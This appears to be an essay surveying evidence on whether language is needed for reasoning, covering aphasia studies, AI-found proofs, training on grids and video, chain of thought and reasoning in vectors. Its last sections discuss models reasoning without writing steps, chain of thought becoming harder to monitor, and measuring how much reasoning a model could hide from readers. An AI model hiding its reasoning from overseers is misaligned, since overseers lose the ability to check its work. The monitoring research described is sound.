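Scale must be part of any explanation, since small models trained on the same kind of text reason badly. But it can't be the whole explanation if equal amounts of different data give such different results. Of the other two explanations, Rothschild underrates the record of thought. The bicycle message is a good example of the format, but it contains no reasoning. The web also contains texts that do, such as the insurance claim, the police advice and the argument about who forgot to lock the shed.

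### The objection from neuroscience

People who lose their language mostly keep their ability to reason, which we might not expect if language made general reasoning possible. Xie and Alanwar cite studies of people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, who could still do arithmetic and algebra and work out what other people were thinking. Using brain scans, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have identified a network of brain regions that responds when people hear or read sentences, but not when they do sums, watch actions or reason about other minds. Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't depend on it.

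Kyle Mahowald and others applied a similar distinction to language models in 2024. According to *Lost in Translation* (2024), their view is that the models have excellent *formal* competence, the ability to produce fluent and grammatical text, but lack robust *functional* competence, the ability to use language to reason and get things done. The distinction is still useful because a system could write fluently but reason poorly. Rothschild imagines one that is asked why American states have different birds as mascots and replies that birds build nests in many states. But the claim that models lack functional competence is much less plausible now.

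Lupyan and colleagues reply that two systems can be separate in an adult brain even though one needed the other to develop. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Adults with aphasia usually still understand other people's beliefs, which suggests that language helps build this ability but is not needed to keep it. Similarly, someone may need number words to learn arithmetic and still be able to do it after losing them.

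Language also seems to help adults with some kinds of thinking while they do it. People with aphasia can find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in being red, and some do worse on reasoning tests that use no words. Healthy people get worse at learning rules when another task interferes with their use of language. The evidence from aphasia is therefore less one-sided than it first appears. It still counts strongly against the idea that people think *in* language, but Lupyan and colleagues don't claim that people do.

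Rothschild's claim about people is moderate too. It is only that language makes some inferences much easier, which Rothschild says is compatible with Fedorenko's finding that no tested form of thought requires language. People learn about objects and other people before they can talk, and they learn a great deal without words afterwards, but a model trained only on text has only that text to learn from. So language could explain the abilities of language models even if Fedorenko is entirely right about people.

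The objection is relevant to a different question, whether the models *reason* in words. A model can learn from language and then compute in some other form, as Claude does when it counts the characters in a line without any number words appearing in the J-lens. Xie and Alanwar think AI systems should use language to communicate but not as their internal format. They acknowledge this would make the systems harder to audit.

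### What do the 2026 proofs add?

Language models are no longer poor at the careful reasoning that logic and mathematics require, as Rothschild conceded they were in 2024. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The previous month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

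These results rule out the simplest version of the idea that models copy human conclusions, since nobody had reached these conclusions before. They also fit poorly with Farrell and colleagues' prediction that models will be least accurate in rare or new situations. They fit Levine's version better, because mathematical writing records methods as well as theorems, so a model could learn from people how to approach a problem and then solve one that they couldn't.

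Rothschild thinks that reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer, support the thesis. They do show that language can be useful for storing intermediate results. But mathematics is an odd test of a claim about *general* reasoning, because Rothschild mainly explains everyday inference, where the conclusion is likely but not certain, and treats strict deduction as the weak point of neural networks.

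The proofs also relied on a formal language rather than a natural one. The Riemann proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Lean is compact and abstract, as Rothschild's argument requires, but people can't use it for everyday communication. Its success supports the broader idea that a good symbolic format helps with reasoning, but is weaker evidence that English does.

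A checker like Lean also lets a model learn from more than human writing. Developers can have a model attempt a problem many times, check the answers automatically and reinforce the attempts that worked. This kind of training can even work without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became better than any person by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show that computation can create information that a learner didn't have before, even though the rules determine everything that happens on the board. Some of the mathematical ability of recent models probably comes from this kind of practice rather than from language.

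However, practice works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and text may be indispensable for getting those first successes. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and at each step only one of 1,000 possible moves works. A model that chooses at random would need about 10³⁰ attempts to find the proof once, so it would never get any feedback to learn from. If it has learned enough from mathematical writing to choose the right move half the time, it needs about 1,000 attempts. Finzi and colleagues cite work in which training on ordinary language helped models prove theorems in formal languages, which is consistent with this argument. AlphaZero didn't need this head start because even a chess game between two terrible players ends in a result it can learn from, while a failed proof usually provides no such feedback.

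## What can models do without language?

Rothschild predicts that no system trained without language will reason well about causes, agents and numbers together. Several recent experiments with coloured grids and video seem to count against this prediction, though most involve more language than their titles suggest.

Researchers can leave language out of a model's training data, or they can stop a trained model from writing anything before it answers. The results can differ, because language could be excellent training data but a poor medium for working out answers, or the reverse.

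### Grids before text

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used no language in the first stage of training. They trained models on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once, each according to a rule based on its neighbours. Each grid was 12 × 12, with ten possible states per cell, and the rule was a small neural network with random weights. They cut the grids into 2 × 2 blocks and treated each of the 10,000 possible blocks as a token. Each training sequence contains about 50 successive grids and uses a new rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the grids so far to predict the next block well.

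After training on 164 million of these tokens, the models moved on to ordinary text, mathematics or code. The researchers then measured perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Starting with grids lowered the final perplexity by 4% to 6% in models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters, so a score of 10 would become about 9.5. These models also needed less text to match the score of a model that had skipped the grids.

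The researchers then gave other models a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of web text, ten times as much data. The models that started with grids still had 5% lower perplexity. All of these models later trained on billions of tokens of web text, so a bit more of it at the start added little, while the grids gave them practice in picking up an unfamiliar rule from context. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers. This fits the standard account of recall, in which MLP layers store facts, because the grids contained no facts to store.

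The effect on reasoning was smaller and less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

Lee and colleagues would eventually like to train models almost entirely on artificial data, with a limited amount of text added for meaning. Their experiment is far from that goal, since the grids made up less than 2% of the tokens for the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on web text. A model can learn some of what text teaches from data with no words in it, but nobody would expect coloured squares to teach it about thieves and bicycles, and the experiment did not test this.

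### Video models and visual puzzles

Video is a better test because it shows causes and agents. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025), Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues compared a video model, CogVideoX1.5-5B, with a language model of similar size, Qwen3-4B. One of their tests was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

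The language model received the grids as lists of numbers. The video model received short clips that showed the first grid for half the time, then the second. To solve a new puzzle, the video model generated a clip from the opening frame, and the researchers took the last frame as its answer. The researchers adapted both models to the puzzles in the same way, by training a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

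With two attempts per puzzle, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8.00%. The video model also did better at Sudoku and Connect Four, and it learned to find paths through grids from as little as a tenth of the examples the language model needed. The language model did better at chess, probably because its training text included so much about the game.

Some of this advantage comes from the format of the puzzles. The two models were about equal at predicting patterns in a single row of cells, and the video model did better only on two-dimensional grids. A single row is easy to represent as a line of text, but when a grid is given as a list of numbers, a language model has to infer which cells are above which. Much larger language models also did better than the video model. With one attempt, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved 21%, compared with 12.5% for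 the video model.

The video model, CogVideoX, had also learned partly from language. It generates video from written descriptions, so its training paired clips with text. During the puzzles, the researchers gave it the same neutral text input every time, so the text could not help it with any particular puzzle.

The boldest claims are about Google's Veo 3, a video model. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it an image and an instruction, with no extra training, and judged the eight-second video it produced. They tested 62 kinds of task and found that it could, for example, simulate floating objects, choose which objects fit in a backpack and move a circle through a maze. It solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

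Ten attempts is generous, since a model that solved each maze one time in seven would score about the same. But the improvement between versions is large. There was also a test related to number, in which Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture on a white background. The count came out right in up to 93% of cases, again with ten attempts. (A model could manage this by moving every animal it finds, without representing how many there are.)

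Wiedemer and colleagues compare the frames of a video to written reasoning steps, because each frame can advance the solution slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, beat the video model Veo 3 on small mazes drawn in text characters, but it fell behind on 9 × 9 mazes and did poorly when given the maze as an image. Working through a spatial problem in pictures seems to help.

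Yet Veo 3 still depends on language. It takes written instructions, and rewording them changed its success rate on one symmetry task by 64 percentage points. In the public version, a language model also rewrites each instruction. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation from the image alone, so the video model probably contributed to solving those tasks.

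Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 more systematically in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* and were less impressed. The model kept scenes consistent over short periods but did poorly at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. Newer video models may well do better. However, even a perfect score from a model like Veo 3 would not refute Rothschild, because the model learned from captions.

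### Raw video

Training on video without captions comes closer to testing what models can do without language. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a single model from scratch on text, raw video, captioned images and video labelled with actions. The model learns to predict the next text token and to turn noise into the next image frame, by minimising a weighted sum of the two errors. Adding raw video did not noticeably harm the model's language ability.

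The model could also predict what it would see after a movement. According to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*, most of this ability came from the general mixture of data, and 1% of the usual navigation data was enough for competitive results. The model could also follow the instruction "get out of the shadow!", although it had never seen commands of that type in training. That takes some knowledge of both shadows and English, so the model was combining the two sources. Adding more text also improved the images it generated.

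The study also suggests why video has been slow to catch up. For a fixed amount of computing power, developers have to choose between a larger model and more data. Computing cost is roughly the number of parameters N times the number of training tokens D. If the best D grows as the cost to the power a, the best N grows as the cost to the power 1 − a, and therefore

D ∝ N^(a / (1 − a)).

Tong and colleagues estimated a at 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision, which gives exponents of about 1.13 and 1.70. The amount of visual data needed per token of text therefore grows roughly as N^0.57. It is about 14 times larger at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and about 51 times larger at a trillion. The larger figures are extrapolations, but they help explain why a method that worked for text did not immediately work for video. They also fit Rothschild's point about compactness.

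In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model that had already learned from text, on 7 million silent YouTube clips. A vision encoder turned each frame into a series of vectors, and the model had to predict the next vector. The researchers then trained both this model and a copy that had not been trained on the video to answer questions about images.

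The model trained on the video scored 2.9 points higher on tests about videos and 5.1 points higher on tests about images. Predicting captions instead of vectors did not improve the results further. So a model can learn something useful from video without descriptions. But the improvement appeared in the first 30% of the video training and then levelled off, which looks more like adapting to the encoder's output than steadily learning how the world works.

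The text results were similar. The average over 14 tests was 48.9% with video and 48.0% without. The video model scored higher mostly because it lost less of its mathematical ability during the later training on images. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, the scores were 72.2% with video and 72.3% without, so the test detected no gain in everyday physics from the seven million clips. One reason could be that the frames were five seconds apart, too long a gap to show a cup falling.

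Captions were involved here too, though indirectly. SigLIP, which encoded the videos, had learned to represent images by matching them with text. People's descriptions had therefore already influenced which features of the videos reached the language model.

### Answering questions about a video without watching it

Scores on video tests can also be misleading, because a model may not need the video. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models only the questions and the answer options from three well-known tests:

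| Test | Random guessing | GPT-5, no video | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no video |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8% | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 57.1% | 63.4% |

Some questions in this kind of data are easy to guess. If someone is pouring cooking oil and the options are the floor, the sink, the counter and the wok, a model can guess the wok. Others require knowledge, such as what people hold on to when they climb down a cliff. Larger and newer models improved mainly at answering without the video, while the benefit of adding the video often stayed flat or fell.

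VideoMME is one of the four video tests that Hwang and colleagues used. Their model scored 45.2% on it with the video, slightly less than GPT-5 scored without. The two models differ hugely in size, so this is not a fair contest, but it does show how far a knowledge of what usually happens can substitute for seeing what did happen. (GPT-5 had learned from images as well as text. Only its input was restricted to text.)

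The same problem affects training. In a popular set of training questions about images and videos, GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% without seeing the images or videos. Zhang and colleagues trained a model without those questions, and it scored up to 6.2 points higher than one trained on the full set.

Rothschild's prediction therefore still stands, but mostly because none of the work covered here has tested it. Every model that could reason about varied scenes had learned from text or captions, or through an encoder that had. The results weaken the more extreme view that models learn nothing useful for reasoning except from language, but they fit a more modest version of Rothschild's claim, that language is the most efficient training material we know of.

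### What a written step adds

A model that has learned from language might still need words to reason. Most recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. In the standard early demonstration, in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed the language model PaLM a few worked examples with written steps, and its score on the math benchmark GSM8K rose from 18% to 57%.

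Part of the benefit comes from how a transformer is built. Each layer uses the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it outputs a token. If a model has 40 layers and each step of a calculation takes two of them, it can do at most 20 steps in a row. Writing a token removes this limit because the token goes back in at the first layer, and the next step has all 40 layers available again. Over 100 tokens, the longest possible chain grows from 40 layers to 4,000. Processing more text at once does not have this effect, because attention can bring information from earlier positions into later layers but never back into earlier ones.

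For example, a task might be to start with 7, multiply by 3, keep only the last two digits, and repeat this 100 times. The sequence begins 7, 21, 63, 89, 67, 1. A person with a pencil can do this easily, and so can a model that writes down each result. The model in the example could not do 100 steps silently, but it could still get the right answer if it knew that the sequence returns to 7 every 20 steps, since 100 is a multiple of 20. So the limit applies to a particular method, and a model may find a shorter one.

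*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument measurable by defining a network's "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through an interpretable step such as a written word. The paper gives upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and comes with a tool that calculates them for other networks. Mixture-of-experts models probably have less opaque depth than ordinary ones. A network may learn in training to use far less depth than these limits allow.

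A model might also settle on an answer before it writes any steps, in which case the steps wouldn't affect the answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) looked for signs of the final answer in the activations early in a chain of thought. It found a rough signal, but one weaker than what the model could produce by answering directly. In tasks that combine several steps, a clear signal appeared only near the end, so in those tasks, at least, the model seems to use the written steps to reach its answer.

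### Reasoning in vectors

By the depth argument, anything passed from the last layer back to the first would extend the computation, whether or not it is a word. A token passes back relatively little information, because a choice from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries only about 17 bits, while the vector it came from has hundreds or thousands of entries.

In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips the token. The model takes the vector at the end of its last layer and uses it directly as the next input. After several such vectors, it switches back to words and gives its answer. Hao's group trained GPT-2 to do this on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through many statements and avoid dead ends:

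| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Write out the steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradual training, but no vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On the mathematics problems, reasoning in vectors worked much better than answering without intermediate steps, but worse than reasoning in words. On the logic puzzles, vectors seemed to work far better than words. The researchers' explanation is that a vector can keep several possible next steps open at once, while a written sentence commits the model to one.

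The last two rows, however, show that most of the improvement on the logic puzzles came from the training schedule. "Gradual training" means that the model first learned from written solutions, and the researchers then replaced the written steps with vectors, a step at a time. Without this schedule, Coconut did no better than answering immediately. A model that was trained gradually but used no vectors did almost as well as Coconut on the logic puzzles. Only the mathematics results show a clear benefit from the vectors themselves.

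Coconut solves problems without writing any steps, but it needed written steps to learn how. Most later methods work the same way. CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues published in 2025, trains one model to solve problems with and without written steps, and pushes the activations just before the answer to be the same in both cases. GPT-2 trained this way did as well on GSM8K as it did with written reasoning.

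Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) instead built a model that can run the same block of layers many times before it outputs each token. More repetitions improved its results on reasoning tests. The model did not need special training on worked solutions, but it did learn from a large amount of ordinary text.

These designs make a model's reasoning harder to check. With six vectors, a 12-layer GPT-2 can run through a chain of roughly 84 layers, instead of 12, before it produces anything readable.

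### Reasoning that ordinary models don't write down

Ordinary language models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This could be because Astra does more reasoning without writing it out, but there could be other reasons.

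Researchers can measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can solve. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to do this on a common scale and covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use. One of its measures of difficulty is how long people take to solve a problem. Redwood Research suggests that AI companies track the result as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could hide from someone who reads its chain of thought.

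The limit on serial depth doesn't rule out this kind of progress. A newer model may have more layers, and it could also make better use of the same number by working on several parts of a problem in parallel or remembering results that an older model had to calculate. Knowing that the sequence of last digits repeats every 20 steps is a small example. Problems that need a long chain of steps and have no such shortcut should still require writing out the steps, unless developers adopt designs like Coconut.

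A model may still use words in reasoning that it doesn't write down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently worked out how many legs a spider has, "spider" appeared in its J-space and helped determine the answer. Mythos 5.2 could be using longer chains of unspoken words, or relying more on processing that has no close match in the vocabulary. Its score on a test without written reasoning would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the activations.
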